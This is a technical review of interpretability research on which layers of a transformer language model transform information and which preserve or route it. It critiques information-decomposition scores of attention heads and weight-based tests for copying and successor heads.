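# Where in depth language models transform representations and where they preserve or route information

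## What it means for a layer to preserve, route or transform information

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure but different learned weights. Text enters the stack as a sequence of vectors, each layer changes those vectors, and a final step turns the result into a prediction.

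Two studies conclude that a language model's layers do different work despite their similar designs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, and Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, both report that the middle layers combine information into something new. On this view, the layers near the input and the output mostly keep what is already there or pass it along. Testing that claim requires some agreement on what a layer can do to a vector, which depends on how the layer is built.

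### The parts of a layer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. An embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, so a text of n tokens becomes n vectors, one per position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Training pushes the model towards good predictions but doesn't specify how the layers in between should produce them, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out.

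Between embedding and unembedding, the model keeps and updates a vector at every position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector has hundreds of components in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing itself. Each part of a layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

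Every layer has two such parts, or sublayers. The first is the attention block, a set of attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a weight for the current position and for each earlier one (later positions are off limits, since the model generates from left to right). These weights sum to one and fix how much the head takes from each position. A second computation fixes what the head writes. It multiplies each source vector x by the OV matrix, the product of the head's value and output matrices, and adds up the results:

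head output at position i = sum over j ≤ i of (weight of j for i) × x_j × W_OV

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head attends and what it writes are separable computations. Two heads can attend to the same previous token, with one copying it unchanged and the other writing something quite different. Attention is also the only way one position can affect another.

The second sublayer is the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. One such function, relu, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function between them, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

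Before each sublayer comes a normalisation step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift; the variant RMSNorm skips the subtraction. The sublayer works on this rescaled copy, while the stream itself continues at its old size. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, Zhang and colleagues write the whole layer as:

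a = Attention(Norm(h))

m = MLP(Norm(h + a))

next h = h + a + m

The vectors a and m are the updates from the attention and MLP sublayers, and a + m is the layer's update. The MLP's input already includes a.

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). For these models, a and m stand for the normalised outputs, and the sum in the third line still holds. Other designs change the sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with manifold-constrained hyper-connections. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains that this scheme replaces the single stream with several parallel ones and mixes them through learned matrices. This mixing can itself rearrange information between layers, so findings from single-stream models may not carry over.

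Models also differ in how many layers they have, so studies often compare them by normalised depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 12 of 24 and layer 48 of 96 are both at 0.5. Researchers can then plot different models on one axis, but layers at the same normalised depth do not necessarily do the same job. There is also no common boundary between "outer" and "middle" layers.

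### What the three verbs mean

Nearly every layer preserves information in the sense that its input could be worked out from its output, so that definition is useless for telling layers apart. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last position. These vectors are real-analytic functions of the model's weights, so exact collisions can happen only on a set of weight values with measure zero, and ordinary training has probability zero of landing on that set. No collisions appeared in billions of comparisons on six models.

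The final vector is computed from the vectors at any earlier layer, so those vectors must identify the prompt too. The same work includes an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's vectors, one position at a time, by trying candidate tokens until one matches. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and coarse rounding can give different prompts the same vectors. Even so, the theorem makes it hard to argue that middle layers stand out by irretrievably discarding the input. Layers differ in how hard the prompt is to recover. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same inversion problem and attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently.

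A layer preserves information if it leaves that information recoverable in the same form. This means that a method that could extract the information from the residual stream before the layer can also extract it afterwards, without being adapted.

Transforming needs similar care, since in the classical theory of information no computation adds anything. By the data processing inequality, a function of X cannot have more mutual information with Y than X itself has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, yet a reader without the means to decrypt it can predict almost nothing from it. Their remedy is to fix in advance a family V of predictors that the reader may use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average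 prediction loss (measured as negative log-likelihood) that any member of V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

This quantity equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V is limited, computation can increase the quantity, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the case that matters most for language models, where V contains only linear predictors. In that case, a vector may hold a great deal of information about Y, but in a form that lets linear predictors use very little of it.

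A layer transforms information, then, when it computes something that was not available in that form before. This definition depends on the reader. A layer that makes a grammatical relation linearly readable transforms the representation for a linear reader, but may not for a more powerful reader that could already extract the relation. Every study of depth therefore requires a choice of reader, or of some substitute for one, and that choice varies between studies.

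Routing means moving information from one token position to another without changing its content. It is hard to distinguish from transforming when a head's OV matrix writes the copied information in a new direction of the residual stream. A linear probe trained at the destination could then recover all the copied information, but a probe trained at the source would fail when applied at the destination. Whether this counts as the same content is a matter of convention. A head also copies only part of a vector when the stream is wide, because it typically works through only 64 or 128 dimensions.

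### One layer that does all three

A toy layer illustrates the definitions. It has two positions, each holding two numbers, and no normalisation. Position 1 holds (1, 0) and position 2 holds (0, 0).

The layer has one head, whose OV matrix is the identity, so the head writes its input unchanged. At position 2, the head puts all its attention weight on position 1 and routes information by adding position 1's vector, (1, 0), to position 2. At position 1, the head can attend only to position 1 itself, so it adds a second copy of (1, 0). The vector there becomes (2, 0), which is longer but has the same direction.

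The MLP then adds (0, relu(x1)), where x1 is the first number at that position. At position 2, this turns (1, 0) into (1, 1).

| Stage | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the layer | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After the head | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| After the MLP | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

The second number is a new feature, and the first is still where it was. A single layer has routed, transformed and preserved information, so choosing one label for the whole layer would require weighing these operations against one another.

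The same component can transform information on one set of texts and copy it on another, because whether a feature is new depends on the inputs. For example, if x1 is never negative, relu(x1) equals x1, so the MLP only copies x1. If x1 can also be −1, relu(x1) is 0, 0 and 1 for inputs of −1, 0 and 1. No linear function of x1 produces those values, so a linear reader that needs them benefits from the MLP.

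### Why preservation is the default

The toy layer needs no extra mechanism to keep the first number. The term h in "next h = h + a + m" carries the input forward, so a layer whose updates are zero leaves it unchanged. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". A layer deletes information by adding its negative. If the MLP had added (−x1, relu(x1)) instead, position 2 would have gone from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the layer would have transformed the first number without preserving it. Elhage and colleagues report hints of such deletion in real models, including MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

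Older work on BERT, a model that fills in masked words, shows how much difference the h term makes. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) divided the output of each attention block into a part that came from other positions, called mixing, and a part that came from the position itself, called preserving. In BERT-base, mixing made up 97% of the total when judged by attention weights alone, and 85% when measured by the vectors that the heads move. Including the residual connection reduced it to 22%, and including normalisation as well reduced it to 19%.

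These percentages do not apply to today's chat models. Kobayashi and colleagues left out the MLP, and they note that BERT is mostly trained to reproduce words it can already see, which favours preservation. A model that predicts the next token has to turn the vector for one word into a prediction of another. But the drop from 85% to 22% came from counting one extra term, which is present in every layer of a standard transformer.

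*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that in models that normalise before each sublayer, the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. Nearly any layer will therefore appear to preserve information if the test is how similar its output is to its input. It is more informative to measure what each part adds. Some parts must add something, because without any updates the embedding would go straight to the unembedding and the model could only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

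### The claim about depth and how to test it

Zhang and colleagues claim that, in mathematical and symbolic reasoning, outer layers mainly preserve and route input features, while middle layers reorganise them into representations of the underlying rule. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which the middle layers hold information that components carry only jointly and the layers towards both ends hold duplicated information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) later repeated this description. Zhang and colleagues call their distinction between preserving and combining an "operational criterion", so their scores are proxies for the processes defined above.

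There are four kinds of evidence: statistics of how strongly components respond while the model generates text, the weights and updates themselves, the content that a trained reader can extract from the stream at each depth, and interventions that remove or alter a component. They can disagree without any of them being wrong. At position 2 of the toy layer, for example, response strength cannot distinguish the copying head from one that writes (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), because both outputs have length one. The OV matrix shows this difference, but not whether any later layer uses what the head has moved. A reader trained on the stream will find the new second number whether or not the model uses it.

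Interventions do test use, but they have their own bias. Removing the MLP leaves position 2 at (1, 0), missing one feature, while removing the head leaves it at (0, 0), because the MLP then has nothing to transform. By this test, the head, which only routes information, matters more than the MLP, which transforms it.

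## Scoring attention heads by information decomposition

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (January 2026) and Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) used nearly the same method, which neuroscientists had earlier used to compare regions of the human brain. The method records how strongly each attention head responds at each token as a model generates an answer. It then measures how well two heads' responses at one token predict both heads' responses at the next. It splits that prediction into 16 parts and keeps two of them, the composition score and the preservation score.

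### From head outputs to time series

Both studies measure the L2 norm, or length, of each head's output (its weighted sum of value vectors) at every step of generation. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared components, so an output of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. A 100-token response gives 100 norms for each head.

The calculation then runs over all pairs of heads, whether or not the two are in the same layer. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs. Each pair supplies four quantities: the two norms at the current token, X1 and X2, and the two norms at the next token, X1′ and X2′. The starting point is the information that the current norms provide about the next ones, known as the time-delayed mutual information:

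I(X1, X2; X1′, X2′)

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the norms follow a Gaussian distribution, so it depends only on correlations. For two single variables with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²) nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The estimate misses any relationship that leaves the correlations at zero.

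### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The total does not show whether two heads duplicate or complement each other. Williams and Beer proposed a way to divide such totals, called partial information decomposition, in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). Suppose two sources, X1 and X2, carry information about a target Y. Redundant information is available from either source alone. Unique information is available from one source and not from the other, so each source has its own unique part. Synergistic information is available only from the two sources together. The parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

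I(X1; Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2; Y) = Red + Un2

I(X1, X2; Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

Coin flips can illustrate both redundancy and synergy. If X1, X2 and Y all record the same flip, the sources carry one redundant bit about Y. If X1 and X2 record separate flips and Y records whether they differ, the sources carry one synergistic bit, because together they determine Y but neither alone gives any information about it.

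Most cases are less clear, because three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Researchers have to define one of the parts themselves, and they have proposed many definitions. Zhang and colleagues use the minimum-mutual-information rule, or MMI, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts:

Red = min{ I(X1; Y), I(X2; Y) }

Under this rule the weaker source never has any unique information, and if the sources are equally informative, neither has any.

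The rule Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used is less certain. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's original formula, which takes the minimum separately for each value of Y and then averages these minimums. But Riedl and Rosas, in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the study as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers.

### Sixteen parts and two scores

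The target is the pair of heads at the next token, so it can hold information redundantly, uniquely or synergistically, just as the sources can. Integrated information decomposition, set out in *Beyond integrated information* (2019), therefore splits the total information by how the pair holds it at the current token and at the next. There are four classes at each token (redundant, unique to head 1, unique to head 2 and synergistic), which makes 16 parts. The composition score is the part that is synergistic at both tokens, and the preservation score is the part that is redundant at both.

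Computing the parts takes two stages. The first produces 16 overlapping amounts with an extended version of MMI. The redundancy between a set of sources and a set of targets is the smallest mutual information between any member of the one and any member of the other. The second stage removes the overlaps by subtraction. For the present, the synergistic part of any amount is:

synergy = amount from both heads together − amount from head 1 − amount from head 2 + redundant amount

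The same subtraction then applies to the next token.

Each head's final scores are averages over all its partners and over the prompts. Zhang and colleagues subtract a head's preservation score from its composition score and call the head composition-oriented if the result is positive. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues instead rank all heads by synergy, rank them again by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other. Their result is purely relative, so some head comes first and another last even in a model whose heads barely differ.

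### Two pairs of heads with known answers

Two artificial pairs of heads show what affects the scores. In both pairs, each head's norm is Gaussian with an autocorrelation of 0.8 between consecutive tokens, so its current value provides −½ ln(1 − 0.64) = 0.511 nats of information about its next value.

If the two heads have identical norms at every token, either head predicts everything that the pair predicts, so all 16 overlapping amounts equal 0.511. Subtraction leaves 0.511 in the redundant-to-redundant part and zero everywhere else. The preservation score is 0.511 and the composition score is 0, which makes sense for two copies.

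Now suppose that the heads are independent. Each one predicts its own next value and reveals nothing about the other's. The total is 1.022 nats, and the natural description is that each head carries 0.511 nats of unique information forward. The MMI rule gives this instead:

| Now ↓ / Next token → | Redundant | Unique to head 1 | Unique to head 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
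| Unique to head 1 | 0 | 0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |
| Unique to head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 | −0.511 |
| Synergistic | 0.511 | −0.511 | −0.511 | 1.022 |

The preservation score is 0 and the composition score is 1.022, although the heads carry no information jointly. The negative entries offset the excess, so the table's total is also 1.022.

The error comes from taking minimums. Together, the heads provide 0.511 nats about head 1's next value and 0.511 nats about head 2's. These are different predictions that happen to be the same size, but the rule counts them as 0.511 nats of shared information about both next values. Neither head alone predicts both next values, so the subtraction for the present counts all 0.511 nats as synergistic.

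The result is similar when the target is both next values together. Each head provides 0.511 nats and the pair provides 1.022, so the synergistic amount is 1.022 − 0.511 − 0.511 + 0.511 = 0.511. For either next value alone, the synergistic amount is 0. The subtraction for the next token then gives 0.511 − 0 − 0 + 0.511 = 1.022.

Real heads will usually fall between these extremes. For example, if two heads each have an autocorrelation of 0.8, and their norms correlate at 0.5 at the same token and at 0.4 one token apart, the preservation score is 0.087 and the composition score is 0.934. Each head's next value in this process still depends only on its own present value and noise the two heads partly share.

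The composition score also depends on how slowly the heads' norms change. For two independent heads, it equals twice the smaller of the amounts of information that each head's norm provides about its own next value. The score rises from 0.288 when both autocorrelations are 0.5 to 1.661 when both are 0.9. A layer can therefore get a high composition score because its heads' norms change slowly and are nearly independent of each other.

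### Does a high composition score indicate transformation?

Even without the problem with independent heads, the composition score would be an odd measure of transformation. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues sort the 16 parts into six kinds of information dynamics. One kind, storage, is information that stays in the same element or set of elements. It includes both the redundant-to-redundant and synergistic-to-synergistic parts, so under this taxonomy the preservation and composition scores both measure storage.

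Changes in how information is held fall into other categories. Copying turns unique information into redundant information, and transfer moves information between elements. Upward causation, in which information held by individual elements becomes collective, is probably the closest to "combining", but neither study uses it as a score. A valid composition score would show that two heads jointly held information at one token and still did at the next, but not that they had just combined it.

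Both studies report that disabling high-scoring heads does more damage than disabling others, so the ranking still appears to pick out heads the model relies on. But a head that only moves information can be just as necessary, as in the toy layer.

### Published criticism of the rule

The problem with independent heads is a version of an older objection. Suppose the sources are two independent fair coin flips and the target is the pair of results. Each source provides one bit about the target, so MMI gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, where intuition suggests two unique bits. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports that Harder and colleagues used this example against Williams and Beer's formula, which they said confuses the same amount of information with the same information. The objection therefore applies to the method of Urbina-Rodriguez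 and colleagues whichever of the two formulas they used.

*Novel Inconsistency Results* also disputes the argument, on the grounds that the right answer depends on one's concept of redundant information. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, since some consistent concept of redundancy may well fit the coins, but it is a weaker defence of the claim about layers. Readers will take "information that components carry only jointly" to mean that the components are related, and independent heads are not.

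*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) works out how much a decomposition with two sources and one target depends on the choice of rule. All decompositions without negative parts agree on redundancy minus synergy. They can differ by an amount called the overlap, which is added equally to redundancy and synergy and subtracted from each source's unique information. MMI always picks the largest possible overlap, so it gives the most redundancy and the most synergy of any such decomposition. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) had already pointed out that redundancy is as large as possible in Gaussian systems with a single target variable.

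The choice of overlap rule can change the synergy a lot. Van Santen and colleagues consider a target that equals one only if two fair coins both come up one. Its synergy can be anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5 bits depending on the rule, and MMI gives 0.5. They describe zero overlap as the conservative choice for claims of synergy. For the independent heads, with both next values as the target, zero overlap gives no synergy, while MMI gives 0.511 nats, which the split at the next token then doubles.

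The best argument for MMI comes from *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014). Barrett proved that, for Gaussian variables, every definition in which redundant and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the target reduces to MMI. But the proof requires a target with a single variable, and the composition score needs a target with both heads' next values.

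The result does not extend to that case. One definition in the class, BROJA, assigns each independent head its full 0.511 nats as unique information and gives zero synergy. Norms also cannot be negative, so they can be only approximately Gaussian. Riedl and Rosas call MMI canonical for Gaussian variables but warn that it may be inappropriate elsewhere. They also note that it can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources.

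### Comparing layers without a null model

Scores are also hard to compare between layers, because the balance between synergy and redundancy changes with the amount of noise. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two correlated Gaussian sources that feed one target through fixed weights. With a noise variance of 1, the paper's formulas give 0.779 nats of synergy and 0.607 of redundancy. Raising the variance to 100 reduces synergy to 0.018 and redundancy to 0.051, so redundancy becomes the larger of the two even though the weights haven't changed.

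Dividing each part by the total does not solve this, because the parts do not grow in proportion to one another. Liardi and colleagues instead generate many random systems with the same total information and report where the observed value falls among them. Two of them, Rosas and Mediano, also worked with Urbina-Rodriguez on the study of language models.

The same effect could distort a depth profile. If head norms are less predictable in the outer layers than in the middle ones, the outer layers could look more redundant for that reason alone. Riedl and Rosas accept ranks as an alternative to normalisation when comparing layers, but they also ask for matched null models. For time series, they recommend shuffling the data in blocks. They also advise reporting a second redundancy measure that can disagree with the first. By that standard, Williams and Beer's formula would be a poor check on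 MMI, since both give one bit of redundancy for the two coins.

Short series add another bias because they tend to make estimates of mutual information too high, and Riedl and Rosas warn that this inflates synergy. For two unrelated series of 100 random numbers each, the Gaussian estimate of the total averages about 0.02 nats instead of zero. The error grows if the series change slowly, because neighbouring values then add less new evidence.

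Neither of the two language-model studies describes using shuffled series in its estimation procedure. A simple null would pair one head's norms from one response with another head's norms from a different response. This would keep each head's autocorrelation but remove most of the relationship between the heads. The Gaussian example suggests that these mismatched pairs would still have high composition scores. The useful measurement would be the difference in scores between real and mismatched pairs, and whether that difference also peaks in the middle layers.

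### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used 60 prompts, ten for each of six task types: grammar correction, part-of-speech tagging, simple arithmetic, common sense, abstract and creative thinking, and emotional and social understanding. The prompts included requests to correct "He go to school every day" and to suggest a sport that people could play on Mars. The models generated 100 tokens in response to each prompt.

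The team scored the attention heads of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they scored experts instead. Experts are the many smaller networks within an MLP sublayer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In every model, the average synergy-redundancy rank was highest in the middle layers and lower towards both ends. They call the middle layers the synergistic core and the rest the redundant periphery.

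Experts show the same shape, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to attention. It could still have a different cause in experts, because an expert that the router does not select contributes nothing at that token, so the series may partly reflect the router's selections. The comparison between models covers only the shape of the curves, because the authors rescale each model's ranks to run from 0 to 1 before plotting them together. A model with small differences between layers can therefore look just like one with large differences.

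To find out where the pattern comes from, the team scored released snapshots of Pythia-1B from throughout its training. Scores from the earliest snapshots showed no clear structure across depth. The rise and fall appeared gradually and then stabilised. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it cannot produce the profile by itself. This is good evidence that training creates the pattern, but it does not show what the pattern consists of. Training could equally make the norms of middle-layer heads steadier or less similar to those of other heads, and either change would raise their composition scores.

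The paper also treats the pairwise scores as networks, with heads or experts as nodes. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning short, strong paths connect its nodes. The redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning it divides into clusters. Human brain networks show the same contrast, which the paper interprets as a sign that brains and language models have converged on similar principles. The MMI rule may contribute to the resemblance. It gives unrelated heads strong synergy links, which would connect much of the network directly, while groups of similar heads form clusters of redundancy.

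### Where the composition-oriented heads are

Zhang and colleagues used a narrower set of texts. They took the models' answers to ten random questions from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The models generated the most probable token at each step, up to 2,048 tokens per answer. In the main case, Qwen3-8B, composition-oriented heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and preservation-oriented heads were more common in the outer layers.

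Four other models gave less regular results:

| Model | Where composition-oriented heads appear | The authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early-to-middle layers | A model with fewer layers may have to start transforming earlier |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad early-to-middle range | A deeper model can spread the same stage over more layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Interleaved with preservation-oriented heads across intermediate layers | A different architecture and training recipe may separate the roles on a finer scale |
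| Gemma 3 12B | A broad, noisy interior region | The model may distribute transformation over many layers |

Zhang and colleagues say all five models show the same qualitative pattern. They respond to the irregularities by saying they never required the strongest region to lie at the exact centre, only that composition-oriented heads should concentrate away from the outermost layers. They add that comparisons between models should use normalised depth.

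The explanations for the Qwen models are not convincing. One attributes an early-to-middle region to the model having fewer layers, and the other attributes it to the model having more. The Qwen3 technical report lists 36 layers for both the smaller 4B model and the main 8B model, and 40 for the 14B, so normalised depth cannot explain the difference between the 4B and the 8B.

The Llama and Gemma results also do not fit well with the earlier study, which reported a rise and fall in both families. The two studies used different prompts and combined the scores differently, and some of their models differed in size. Averaging over each layer can also hide a mixture of head types. Any of these factors could explain the mismatch, and running both scoring methods on the same responses from the same models would help identify the cause.

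"Interior" is therefore a better-supported description than "middle". The composition-oriented region lies between the outermost layers in all five models, but only Qwen3-8B shows a clear concentration in the middle. The weaker claim is also easier to satisfy by chance, since a single peak equally likely to fall on any of 36 layers would miss the first two and the last two 89% of the time. Agreement across five models would be stronger evidence than that figure suggests if the regions were broad and well defined, but in Llama and Gemma they are not.

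### What the norm leaves out

The norm ignores the direction of a head's output, as the toy layer illustrated, so it can hide changes over time. If a head's output alternated between (5, 0) and (0, 5) throughout a response, its norm would stay at 5, and the constant series would contain no information to decompose.

The norm can also change when the content does not. If a head attends to two positions with value vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), putting all its weight on either position gives an output with a norm of 4. Splitting the weight equally gives (2, 2), with a norm of 2.83. Part of each series may therefore reflect how narrowly the head attends, which is closer to routing than to transformation.

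Both studies measure the norm before the output projection, the matrix that turns a head's result into its update to the residual stream. This matrix can enlarge, shrink or rotate the result, so two heads can have the same series of norms while one changes the stream a lot and the other barely changes it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and suggest measures that account for direction. They also regard the omission of MLPs as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues did score MLPs and found a different depth profile.

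Looking only at pairs of heads is a practical compromise. A full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more variables, according to Riedl and Rosas, and models have hundreds or thousands of heads. But three heads can share information that no pair of them reveals. For example, if two fair coins are flipped independently and a third value records whether they differ, any two of the three values are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could miss such interactions, including those between heads and MLPs.

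The choice of time step is what most weakens the link between the scores and the claim about depth. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that time in a transformer can be defined in several ways, and they chose one step per generated token. A head in layer 3 and a head in layer 30 therefore count as simultaneous, even though the later head works on a residual stream that the earlier one has already changed. The calculation doesn't use the order of the layers, so shuffling the layer labels would change the plot of scores against depth but not the scores themselves.

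The composition score thus does not compare what a head receives with what it writes. Zhang and colleagues use separate tests, such as probes for abstract rules, to argue that the high-scoring region transforms information. A more direct test for a single head is to examine its OV matrix.

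## Attention heads that copy and attention heads that change what they carry

An attention head's weights stay the same after training, so researchers can find what its OV matrix does to a token without running the model. They multiply the token's vector by the matrix and check which tokens the result would make more likely. A copying head makes the token it reads more likely, while a head that changes content does this for a different token, such as "Tuesday" when it reads "Monday".

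Researchers have found copying heads at nearly every depth. If the outer layers mainly preserve and route information while the middle layers transform it, these heads should be common near both ends of a model and rare in between. But the test for copying is least reliable in the early layers, which matter a lot to this claim.

### From a weight matrix to token scores

Let E be the embedding matrix, with a row for each token, and U the unembedding matrix, with a column for each token. Elhage and colleagues combine them with a head's OV matrix:

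M = E × W_OV × U

The "Monday" row of M lists how much the head raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary when it attends only to "Monday". The calculation leaves out normalisation and anything later layers do. If the head copies, the largest number in each row tends to be on the diagonal, where the input and output tokens are the same.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it keeps on the same line. A negative eigenvalue means that the matrix flips the vector, and a pair of complex ones means that it rotates vectors in a plane. The copying score runs from −1 to 1:

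copying score = sum of eigenvalues ÷ sum of their absolute values

The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is what links the score to copying. Here are the scores of some possible heads in a model with only three tokens, A, B and C:

| What the head does | Rows of M for A, B and C | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the same token | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
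| Promotes the next token, with A after C | (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) | 1, −0.5 ± 0.87i | 0/3 = 0 |
| Suppresses the same token | (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, −1) | −1, −1, −1 | −3/3 = −1 |
| Promotes the same token and the next | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) | 2, 0.5 ± 0.87i | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Always promotes A | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Promotes the next token, with nothing after C | (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0/0, undefined |

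In the cyclic case, the eigenvalues are 1, −0.5 + 0.87i and −0.5 − 0.87i. They add up to 0, but each has an absolute value of 1, so the score is 0/3.

The score can be misleading. A head that always promotes A gets a perfect score even though it ignores its input. A head that promotes both the input token and its successor scores 0.75, although half of what it writes is new. If the sequence ends instead of looping, a successor head has no score. A head that maps countries to capitals is similar, because it maps "France" to "Paris" but need not map "Paris" to any particular token.

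Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, therefore look for specific relations in M. They list token pairs for 20 relations, such as (Bulgaria, Sofia) for country to capital and (say, say) for copying. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token ranks among the top k in the first token's row. They set k to 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations, with higher values for Llama 3.1 because its vocabulary is larger. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To find heads that suppress a relation, they run the same search on −M.

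Both methods detect a change only because they always decode with the same matrix, the model's own unembedding matrix. The OV matrix is linear, so if a linear probe can extract something from the head's output, another linear probe can extract it from the source vector.

### Copying heads in early, middle and late layers

Induction heads are the best-known copying heads. They continue repeated text. If A B appeared earlier and A appears again, they make the model more likely to predict B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how this works in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so B's position also holds information about A. When A appears again, the induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend to B's position and copies B. *On the Emergence of Induction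 Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because B and the second A have no information in common at the start. Induction also depends on previous-token heads in larger models. In Pythia 1B, removing eight of them reduced accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to zero, according to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026).

An induction head may only copy B, but the model must first identify B as the right token to copy. It does this by matching the current token against information at earlier positions, a step that does not use the OV matrix. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found that the main role of one duplicate-token head is to write a signal that the current token has appeared before. That information comes from comparing two positions, so testing the OV matrix one token at a time cannot show how the head obtained it.

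Name movers are attention heads that copy names. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) found three of them in GPT-2 small while studying how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the end of the sentence, name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its score as the next word. Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. This is copy suppression, and a head that did it perfectly would have a copying score of −1. All five heads are in the last three of the model's 12 layers.

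Elhelo and Geva confirmed from the weights that the three name movers copy names and the two negative name movers suppress them. They also found 21 other name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, six of which Wang and colleagues had already identified as backups. One of the other 15, head 8.11 (layer 8, head 11, counting from zero), has a name-copying score of 0.88. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted that name in only 23% of cases. After examples such as "John->John", this rose to 92%. The OV matrix shows what a head would write if it attended to a name, but not how often it will attend to one.

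### Successors, capitals and classes

The clearest case of a head that changes content is the successor head, which promotes the next item in an ordered sequence. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, tested heads on numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it promoted the token's successor more than any other token in that sequence. They found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, but not in every model they tested. Pythia-1.4B has one, head 12.0, which scores eight times as high as the next best head in the model.

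The successor isn't easy to read before the head acts. When Gould and colleagues applied a trained linear readout to the output of the model's first MLP, the readout produced the successor less than 1% of the time. It usually produced a common next word instead, such as "morning" after "Sunday". The readout was trained to match the model's final predictions, so a probe trained to find successors might do better.

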